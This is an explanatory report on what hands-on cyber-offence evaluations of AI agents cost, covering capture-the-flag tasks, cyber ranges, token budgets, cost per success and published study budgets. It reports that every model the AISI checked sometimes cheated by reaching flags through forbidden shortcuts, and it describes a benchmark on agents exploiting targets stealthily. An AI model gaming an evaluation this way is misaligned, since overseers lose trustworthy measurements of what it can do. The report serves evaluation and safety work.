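# What hands-on cyber evaluations of AI cost, and who can afford them

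## What a hands-on cyber test is and what has to be paid for

A hands-on cyber evaluation tests whether an AI system can break into computers. The evaluator gives an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act) control of a live but isolated machine, sets it a target, and scores what it achieves. Governments use the results to prepare for attackers who have such models, and developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs. The cheaper alternative is a static question set, a fixed list of questions that a model answers in text.

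Developers run these tests on their own models. OpenAI, for example, rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Governments have also set up testing institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Some companies test models commercially. One of them, Irregular, has three test suites that range from small, well-defined challenges to attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Nonprofits run tests too, and the best known, METR, concentrates on software engineering. University groups write public test sets, such as Stanford's Cybench. Any of these groups is a third-party evaluator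 when it tests a model that someone else developed.

### One run, from start to finish

The simplest hands-on test is a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver exploits a weakness to get a hidden string, the flag. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes in detail the runs from an exercise with nine models and 71 CTFs.

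A run begins when a host computer starts a container, a lightweight, isolated software environment that gives the attempt its own copy of the target. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-to-run version of the Stanford set, supplies a container with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. It starts more containers if a puzzle depends on other services.

The model usually runs outside the container, on its developer's servers. The scaffold connects the two. It is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. The scaffold first sends the model a description of its role and the text of the task. The model responds with some commentary and a request to use a tool. AISI offered five tools: a command shell, Python, a disassembler and a decompiler for taking compiled programs apart, and a tool for submitting the flag. The scaffold carries out the request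 inside the container and returns the output to the model, which then sends its next request. If a reply contained no tool request, AISI's scaffold sent an automatic message telling the model to continue.

*CrackMeBench* (2026), a test of reverse engineering, uses the same back-and-forth with the container's network switched off. The host computer checks each answer outside the container, where the agent cannot read the valid passwords.

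AISI stopped a run as soon as the agent submitted the correct flag, the conversation exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or the run had used 2.5 million tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of one, and developers usually price model use by the token. The token budget is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt.

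That budget is large for one puzzle because an agent uses much of it to re-read earlier messages. The scaffold sends them again at each step, so the input keeps growing. Suppose every step adds 500 tokens to the log. At the hundredth step the input is 50,000 tokens, and the inputs for the first hundred steps total 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 2.5 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

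### How a cyber range differs

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. In the ranges that AISI has mostly used, experts arrange the machines, services and weaknesses into a chain, and the agent starts with a foothold inside the network. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Evaluators can use the steps to score how far an agent got, even if it didn't finish.

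Ranges also take far longer. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. Its *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed the range on a budget below 30 million tokens, which is twelve times the cap in the CTF exercise. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

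The newest range, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is a network with stronger security controls. It has no planted chain, so there is no route that its builders left open on purpose. An agent has to find a weakness that the builders may not know about, and when it succeeds, the staff have no reference solution to compare with what it did.

### The cost formula

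The cost of an evaluation programme comes to:

```
total = one-off costs
      + models × tasks × runs per task × (inference + machine cost per run)
      + review labour
```

The costs per run are averages, since an easy CTF may end in minutes and a hard one may use up its whole budget.

**One-off costs** arise before the first model is tested. They cover writing the tasks, building the ranges, timing human experts and a good deal of technical set-up. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* lists the set-up that teams repeated for every new benchmark (isolated infrastructure, connections between agents and models, and scripts to run it all) and introduces a free package that reduces this work to two configuration files. Evaluators working at scale also need a way to audit and control their calls to model providers. AISI observes that teams tend to build such tools from scratch and rarely document them.

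The one-off and recurring costs of a test can differ widely, as they did for Zero Energy. Constantin reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve then took 15.4 hours and $168 of model use.

Building a range is not quite a one-off cost, because the range may need replacing once models can solve it. If twenty models are tested on a range, each accounts for a twentieth of the building cost, but a range that models solve immediately won't be used for that many. The first time AISI tested them on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, although a set-up error had given the models more starting access than planned. This is close to saturation, the point at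 which models solve nearly all of a test and it no longer distinguishes between them. Zero Energy does still distinguish these two models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, and from each other by time and price. But an evaluator who wants to know what the next model cannot do will probably have to build a new range.

**Human baselines**, the measured time and success of experts on the same tasks, are a one-off cost. A computer can check a flag without them, but they help show how hard the tasks are. Without some idea of that difficulty, an outsider can learn little from the fact that the newest models in AISI's CTF exercise solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Expert times also let an evaluator state a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 2.5 million tokens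 per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Even AISI has bought only part of the baseline it would like. It timed experts on somewhat over a third of the tasks in that suite and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for testing the strongest models. In a note, METR (2026) argues in general terms that comparing models with people helps predict performance on entirely new tasks, but that many such comparisons stop being useful once models get very good.

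**Models × tasks × runs per task** gives the total number of runs. AISI's CTF exercise tested 9 models on 71 tasks, with 10 runs per task, for a total of 6,390 runs. Range exercises have fewer but longer runs. In one, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs.

The third factor is the number of repeats. Evaluators run each task several times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. If a model's true success rate is 30%, a single run will fail 70% of the time, and the evaluator may report that the attack is beyond the model. The chance that ten runs all fail is about 3%.

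Ten runs can show that a model has an ability, but they don't measure its success rate precisely. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* independent runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 30% success rate and ten runs, that is about 14 percentage points, and halving it takes forty runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, says its samples were too small for precise success rates. It attributes the expense of cyber evaluation more to repeating many tasks many times than to the price of any one run.

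Repeating runs also lets evaluators calculate the cost per success, which is useful for thinking about real attackers. It is the total cost of all runs at a task divided by the number that succeeded. If 3 of 10 runs succeed, the cost per success is a little over three times the average cost of a run.

**Inference** is the cost of using the model during a run. **Machine cost** is the cost of the computers that hold the container or simulated network while the agent works. For a range, this can mean keeping many machines running for most of a day. The division between the two depends on where the model runs. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used models that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, which replaces a per-token bill with machine hours. The study drew on the CyberGym benchmark but raised the limit on each run from one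 hour to two, because the shorter limit cut off the slowest models disproportionately and would have biased the comparison between large and small models.

**Review labour** is the pay of the staff who launch the runs, fix what breaks and read the transcripts, which log everything the agent wrote and did. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a pass rate shows how many attempts failed but not why, so someone has to read the transcripts. In the 6,390-run exercise, one model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, which would have looked like weak hacking ability from the scores alone. It called the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, largely to enter apologies.

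Errors in the other direction come from cheating, where an agent reaches the flag by a shortcut that the rules forbid. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating had attempted it some of the time. AISI staff therefore review transcripts by hand for all the capability results the institute publishes, which delays the results.

CAISI (2025) judged it infeasible to search all 6,390 transcripts manually and had a panel of language models score them for signs of cheating. Many of the transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. If each were 10,000 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, more than two years of full-time work. Scoring with models replaces some of this labour with more inference, but somebody still has to write the scoring guide.

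### The distance from a static question set

Most of these costs are smaller or absent for a static question set, which needs no container or network. AISI describes the usual method as putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. Writing good questions still takes experts, so the one-off cost remains.

To take made-up but reasonable numbers, a set of 1,000 questions that each use 2,000 tokens, counting both question and answer, would use 2 million tokens in total. That is less than a single CTF run can use under a cap of 2.5 million.

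| Test of one model | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Static question set, 1,000 questions (illustration) | 2 million |
| One CTF run at AISI's cap | up to 2.5 million |
| One run on a cyber range, at the largest budget in AISI's range experiment | up to 100 million |
| 71 CTFs, ten runs each, at AISI's cap | up to 1.8 billion |

The figure in the last row is nearly 900 times the one in the first. That ratio is an upper limit, because a run stops when it finds the flag, and an evaluator could also ask each question ten times, which would lower the ratio to about 90.

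The CTF figures are also based on runs capped at 2.5 million tokens, a limit AISI calls relatively low. AISI keeps the cap there so that results stay comparable across generations of models, and accepts that the scores understate what recent models can do with more tokens.

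## Experiments that vary the token budget

The token cap determines much of a run's cost, and it can also affect the results. Until late 2025, evaluators could mostly ignore the effect on results. AISI says many models got stuck early in a task because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so extra tokens mostly added cost. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that extra tokens did affect the newest models' results.

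### The March 2026 study

AISI and Irregular each tested frontier models on some of their own private cyber tasks, with much higher limits than usual. Some of the models came out before November 2025 and others during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the cap in its CTF exercise. Irregular instead set a cap of 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the scaffold's loop.

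A run that long doesn't fit into a model's context window, so both organisations used compaction, which shortens the log as the run goes on. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version AISI staff used in a wider follow-up. Once the log passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes.

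Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew. In AISI's data they rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, and the two organisations concluded that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field's usual settings.

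Even 50 million tokens may be too few to show the highest success rate a model can reach. McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI runs of ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 CTFs with five runs per task. They measured how fast each model's success rate was rising over the last doubling of tokens before the cap. All ten were gaining more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That is a low threshold, but it means no model had completely levelled off.

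An evaluator can draw such a curve without paying for separate runs at every budget, by running each attempt at the largest budget and recording the token count at which it succeeds. The attempt then counts as a success only at budgets of at least that size. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap, which may not hold if the agent is shown how many tokens it has left.

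Individual runs were cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token cap, and none reached $60. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. But at $10 a run, a suite of 100 tasks with ten runs each costs $10,000 for one model. Repeating the earlier exercise, with nine models and 6,390 runs, would cost about $64,000 at that price in inference alone.

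The tasks are private, so outsiders can't rerun the study. The samples are small, so the exact height of the curve and the point where it flattens are uncertain. AISI and Irregular also couldn't say precisely how much of the gain came from the models and how much from compaction and other scaffold design. The scaffold can't account for all of the gain, because models running on the same type of scaffold gained different amounts.

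McFadyen and colleagues add that they used one simple scaffold throughout, and that a better one could raise scores. Their cyber data come only from runs in which the agent learned whether its flag was correct. That is probably fair for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but it limits how far the result applies to other work.

In other fields, the gains from a bigger budget are uneven. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues gained 0.3 percentage points by raising the budget from about 16 million to 30 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit.

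### Why equal gains need repeated doublings

If success rises with the logarithm of the budget, then

```
success at budget T = success at budget T0 + b × log2(T / T0)
```

where *b* is the number of percentage points that one doubling adds. The gain per doubling stays constant while the size of the doubling keeps growing.

AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If this rate continued, the model would need about 180 million tokens to reach 40% and about 660 million to reach 50%. Going from 5% to 15% would take about 5 million extra tokens per attempt, while going from 40% to 50% would take about 475 million. Cost grows somewhat more slowly than the token budget because successful runs stop early, but on a hard task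 most runs fail and use the whole budget.

The steady slope is an average over tasks that each behave more abruptly. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the token counts at which runs succeed on an individual task fall in a narrow band on a logarithmic scale. Below the band a model almost never solves the task, and above it the success rate levels off. The bands lie at different budgets for different tasks, so each increase in the cap makes a few more tasks solvable.

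Many short runs may not save an evaluator money. If the successes on a task cluster around 30 million tokens, a hundred runs of 1 million tokens will probably all fail. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget. On the three benchmarks where agents work in a persistent environment, the shorter runs did better only when the total budget was large. The advantage appeared somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens on a set of command-line tasks, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. They didn't run this comparison on the cyber tasks, though hacking a live machine resembles those benchmarks more than it resembles answering questions.

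A single run can also go on too long. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, agents made strong early gains, then slowed, and eventually did worse than fresh independent attempts with the same number of tokens. An evaluator therefore needs more than one run, each long enough to reach the band.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's follow-up in mid-2026 compared the tokens a task takes with the time it takes a person. AISI used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own CTFs. For each one it took the cheapest success by any model in the data and set its token count against the expert's time. The points roughly follow a power law:

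```
tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^k,   with k between about 0.7 and 1.0
```

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. These figures count only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which excludes much of the waste. AISI interprets the pattern as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, but says that the scatter around the trend line is significant and that the minimum may change as models improve.

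The relation looks much weaker in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), which covers 500 software tasks. The rank correlation between human-rated difficulty and token use was only 0.32, where 1 means identical rankings. About 11% of the tasks rated at more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. The two findings are compatible because the weaker one counts all the tokens that agents used, including wasted ones, and most of its tasks are fairly similar in difficulty. AISI's and METR's tasks run from minutes to many hours. Someone planning a budget can probably get the right order of magnitude from human time, but can't reliably predict the cost of a particular task.

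The exponent also helps explain why inference bills have risen. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible causes. Models may be taking on tasks that would cost more for a person to do, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. With an exponent of 1 or less, tokens per hour of human work don't rise as tasks get longer. This suggests that longer tasks account for much of the increase, at least for the cheapest successful runs.

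A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it shortens the measured time horizon. When AISI raised the cap on its CTFs from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 at the frontier. The effect is starker on The Last Ones. No model finished it on less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a cap of 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

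The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours long, and AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a penalised logistic fit, which gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task. Because 14 hours is longer than the longest task in May, the estimate is likely an extrapolation.

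The twentyfold increase in tokens lengthened the horizon about sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, and the exponent is 1 or less, the horizon should have lengthened at least twentyfold. Either the models also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix, or the suite has too few long tasks to measure the full increase.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If AISI's earlier estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months. A horizon is hard to interpret without its budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured a 50% horizon of roughly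 three hours at two million tokens, which can't be compared with either of AISI's frontier figures.

### Cost per success

A success rate alone doesn't show what an attack would cost. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes supplementing it with cost per success, which is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If each run costs $1, an attacker using a model that succeeds once in a hundred runs will spend about $100 on average to get in, even though the low success rate makes the model look harmless.

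Irregular gives two examples from its own challenges. On one, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success ($3.81 / 0.017). On the other, the agent had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or about $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat challenges at these prices as practically solved.

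This reasoning applies well to attackers who have many possible targets and lose little when an attempt fails. It applies much less to a spy agency attacking one well-guarded system, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the route. Irregular acknowledges this, and adds that the figure changes with prices and that a real attacker may have better or worse tools than the evaluator.

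In the second case, the successful runs cost $7.15 on average. Nearly all of the $965 was spent on failed runs, most of which presumably ran to the 1,000-turn cut-off. If every successful run cost less than $10, a $10 cap would have cut the cost per success to about $240 without losing any successes.

A cap can also be too low. With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so the cost per success is very high or undefined. As the budget grows, more runs reach the flag and the cost per success falls. Beyond some point, the extra tokens go mainly to runs in which the model has made a fatal error or met a problem it can't solve, and the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular plotted cost per success against budget for some of their difficult challenges, and both found this pattern. The invented numbers below show how this happens, assuming for simplicity that every run uses its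 full budget.

| Cap per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1% | $200 |
| $5 | 5% | $100 |
| $10 | 12% | $83 |
| $20 | 16% | $125 |
| $50 | 18% | $278 |

The curve turns at around $10 per run, where the success rate stops growing proportionally faster than the cost. Doubling the price from $5 to $10 more than doubles the success rate, but doubling it again to $20 raises the success rate by only a third.

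The growing log can make the later part of the curve steeper. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that an agent's cost can grow much faster than its number of steps. Compaction limits this by summarizing the log to keep it below a fixed size, though the summaries may leave out details the agent needs later.

AISI and Irregular suggest that evaluators look for the low point of the curve to estimate capability without overspending. That makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can understate what a model is able to do. In the table, the low point falls at a success rate of 12%, although the model can reach 18%. Across a suite of tasks, it may fall well below the budget needed to solve the hardest ones.

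If no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, and the amount spent becomes the important number. Irregular asks evaluators to report it, since a task that stays unsolved after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2. After *n* independent failures, the highest plausible true success rate (at 95% confidence) is about 3/*n*, so the lowest plausible cost per success is about a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spends $90 on a task without a success can rule out only a cost per success below about $30. Ruling out a cost below $1,000 takes about $3,000 of failed runs on that one task.

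### What a low cap does to the findings

A poorer evaluator can save money by running fewer tasks, repeating them less often or lowering the token cap. The first two mostly make the results less precise. Lowering the cap biases success rates downward, because it can turn successes into failures but never the reverse.

A low token cap also underestimates newer models the most, because they gain more from large budgets. This makes them look closer to their predecessors than they are. The cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and safety decisions usually depend on those tasks. AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, could cross a danger threshold only at the larger budget, in which case an evaluator with little money would report that it is safe.

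Readers often can't correct for this because many sources don't state what limits, if any, the evaluators set. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources that report results on the seven benchmarks in their study, including developers' model reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 don't give the token budget and 57 don't mention a cost cap.

A low token cap does no harm if the model wouldn't do better with more tokens. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which testing institutes from several countries ran two anonymised models on two public CTF sets, Cybench and Intercode, with caps of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. Both models stopped improving meaningfully before 1 million tokens. One model hit the 2.5 million cap in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the cap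 made almost no difference.

So a run that ends at its token cap hasn't necessarily failed because of the cap, and the evaluator can't know without paying for longer runs. A budget that was large enough for earlier models may also be too small for the next one. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance levels off at some budget for models from every release period, but the largest useful budget has grown over time.

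A low token cap seems to distort comparisons between models less than it distorts absolute scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the closed models they most resembled, using 70 tasks, five attempts each and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The matches stayed the same when AISI repeated the exercise with 96 tasks at 50 million tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues likewise report that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens are enough to tell successive generations of models apart, while the full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million. They add that it is hard to predict from such data which new tasks a new model will solve. An evaluator with little money could therefore rank models fairly well but still miss what the best one can do.

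AISI can afford larger budgets, but its 2.5-million-token cap keeps results comparable over time and makes the test hard enough to be useful. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Mythos Preview solved all six every time even with the cap. Without the cap, the suite would already be close to saturation for these models, and AISI would need longer tasks, which cost much more to make than a token limit. However, the cap also means that the scores partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

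For its other results, AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for a test by checking whether models solve additional tasks when given more tokens. Evaluators with less to spend would benefit most from this figure, but someone first has to pay for the long runs needed to establish it.

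### Falling prices against longer tasks

Whether all this gets more expensive depends on a race between cheaper tokens, more efficient models and longer tasks.

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models released several months after the Opus models. On tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The open-weight figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran its own tests through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

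An attacker can take advantage of those prices by choosing the cheapest model that does the job, but an evaluator has to pay for the particular model it wants to learn about. The low price also doesn't buy the same result on long attacks. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older.

Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for the same task. A regression by McFadyen and colleagues on AISI's CTFs implies that, for a task of average difficulty that both could solve, the newest model in their data (April 2026) used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest (April 2025). But they attribute most of the progress between generations, across all their benchmarks, to models solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

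In Irregular's tests for OpenAI, costs did not fall steadily from one model to the next. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about the same per success as GPT-5.5 or slightly more. Irregular then found that successful runs by GPT-6 Astra, the model after that, cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token.

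The price per token does not reliably predict the final bill. *OpenRUA* (2026) compared three Claude models in a robotics experiment, and the model with the cheapest tokens had the highest cost per success, at $93.30. The best performer cost $11.20 per success because it succeeded three times as often and took about a quarter as many turns.

The tasks worth testing are also getting longer, which works against these savings. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows almost sixfold in a year. With an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, the tokens needed for a task at the frontier then grow about 3.5 to 6 times. The fourfold saving in output tokens on the CTFs is similar, so on these numbers the two would roughly cancel out even if prices stayed flat. But AISI found that models released after that estimate substantially exceeded the trend,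 and if the time horizon grows faster, token use would grow faster too.

The cost per run should therefore fall for an evaluator who keeps using tasks of the same length, but probably not for one who wants to find the limits of the newest models. The median cost of a solve on Zero Energy, $168, is already about twice the cost of a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones with Opus. Some software tests use even more tokens. On MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the Opus price of about 85 cents per million tokens, a 1-billion-token run would cost $850, and ten runs of that task would cost almost as much as ten runs of every task in the 100-task suite at $10 a run.

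## What published studies report spending

AISI and Irregular spent heavily to see what larger budgets would change. Most published cyber studies cost far less, and those that disclose a total often report a few hundred dollars for hundreds of runs.

### The disclosed totals

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether agents can exploit a target without giving themselves away. It ran eight models on 14 tasks, each a small vulnerable web application in a container. A panel of three language models read the transcripts and voted on whether the agent had been stealthy. Dawson and Wood planned five runs per model and task, but errors on the model providers' side forced extra passes, and they finished with 771 usable runs. The runs and judging cost $345.42 in total, including $62.30 for judging.

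*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) pitted teams of agents against each other on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Each team had 15 minutes to defend one machine and attack the other team's identical one, with a separate agent for each job. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. The recorded cost of the 23 matches was $194.21, or about $4.50 per team per match. Three of the 46 team entries have no recorded cost, so the true total is probably a little over $200.

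In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared models on attack and defence at fixed levels of spending. They used 39 Cybench tasks for attack and 31 questions from Boss of the SOC for defence. Boss of the SOC is a public exercise in which the agent searches security logs to work out how an intrusion happened. They ran everything three times and stopped most runs at $2.10. The runs behind the main results cost about $331 in total for Cybench and $444 for Boss of the SOC.

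Two larger figures are budgets, not actual spending. *SecProbe* (2026) estimates about $5,000, including a contingency, for one pass through its 353 tasks with nine models and two scaffolds. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), which tests whether agents can find flaws in an application's own business rules, allows $5 and 20 minutes for each of 1,584 attempts. This caps the cost of a full pass at $7,920.

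| Study | Tasks and models | Runs | Total | Cost per run | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Wood | 14 tasks, 8 models | 771 | $345.42 | $0.45 | Model use and judging |
| Balassone and colleagues | 23 matches, 1 model | 46 team entries | $194.21 | about $4.50 | Model use by two agents per team |
| Kassianik and colleagues, Cybench | 39 tasks, 8 models | 933 | about $331 | $0.35 | Model use |
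| Kassianik and colleagues, Boss of the SOC | 31 questions, 8 models (two of them in two settings) | 930 | about $444 | $0.48 | Model use and paid web lookups |
| *SecProbe* | 353 tasks, 9 models, 2 scaffolds | 6,354 | about $5,000 | $0.79 | Estimated model use, with a contingency |
| *Discovery or Memorization?* | One full pass, all systems | 1,584 | at most $7,920 | at most $5 | Spending caps |

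### Why the bills are small

The tasks are short. Dawson and Wood stop an agent after 50 turns, and a Hack The Box match ends within 15 minutes. A StealthBench run cost an average of $0.37, excluding the cost of judging. AISI's runs under a 50-million-token cap averaged about $10 each.

The caps are also low, which affected some results. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell the agents their budgets, so the researchers could replay finished Cybench runs and count what each model would have solved if stopped at $0.80. Going from $0.80 to the full budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4%, but GPT-5.5's only from 91.5% to about 94%. Opus was still gaining as it approached the $2.10 limit, so its score probably understates what it can do.

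Other low caps reduced scores less. Doubling the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash on the log-search questions raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. *Discovery or Memorization?* retried ten tasks with larger budgets, and agents succeeded in 8 of 160 scheduled attempts. At most three of those successes can be due to the larger budgets, because the other five finished within the original limits.

A dollar cap also lets an expensive model do less work than a cheap one. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) avoids this by allowing every model 300 turns on each of 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Prices varied about tenfold across the models tested, so scores under a dollar cap would have partly reflected what providers charge. A time limit would similarly disadvantage models whose providers respond slowly. A turn limit is fairer, but the evaluator can't know the total cost in advance.

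Many of the models are cheap to run. Six of the eight in StealthBench were not frontier models and cost between 25 and 31 cents per run. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 58 cents per run and GPT-5.6 Sol cost 71 cents. Sol would probably have cost more with extended reasoning, which Dawson and Wood had to switch off to make its tool calls work.

Most of the studies also repeat each task only a few times. SecProbe's budget covers one attempt per task with each model and scaffold. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent twice in every setting on 13 Android apps, and Kassianik and colleagues ran each task three times. A model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail all three runs about a third of the time. StealthBench repeated its tasks more often, with about seven runs per model and task.

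Some evaluations cost little because the model refused to do the work. Kassianik and colleagues spent only $1.55 on 117 Cybench runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 106 times. Its cost per success, $0.42, was the lowest in their comparison. After OpenAI verified their account, Sol scored 87.2% in a later set of runs, up from 9.4%, though they caution that other things may have changed between the two dates. Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's special access for security work, but Claude Opus 5 still refused in 42.4% of its runs.

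### StealthBench at a frontier price

StealthBench publishes enough detail to roughly estimate the cost of a more demanding version. Suppose an evaluator keeps the 14 tasks and the judging panel, tests eight models that each cost as much as a current frontier model, and runs every task ten times.

For that price, one can start with Sol's 71 cents per run and scale it up. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a test in which agents build 3D scenes, reports an average of $1.01 per task for Sol and $5.58 for OpenAI's Astra, a ratio of about 5.5. The estimate is then:

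```
runs       = 14 tasks × 8 models × 10  = 1,120
agent      = $0.71 × 5.5               ≈ $3.90 per run
judging    = $62.30 / 770 transcripts  ≈ $0.08 per run
total      = 1,120 × $3.98             ≈ $4,500
```

That is about 13 times the published total. Most of the increase comes from the higher price, because the number of runs rises by only about 45%, from 771 to 1,120.

The price ratio is the weakest assumption. In the 3D test, Claude Opus cost 21 times as much per task as Sol, while in StealthBench Claude Opus 4.8 cost less than Sol. Relative costs depend on the task and the settings, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower than $4,500. A frontier model might also refuse, as GPT-6 Astra did in all 20 of its scheduled attempts in the larger-budget trial of *Discovery or Memorization?*.

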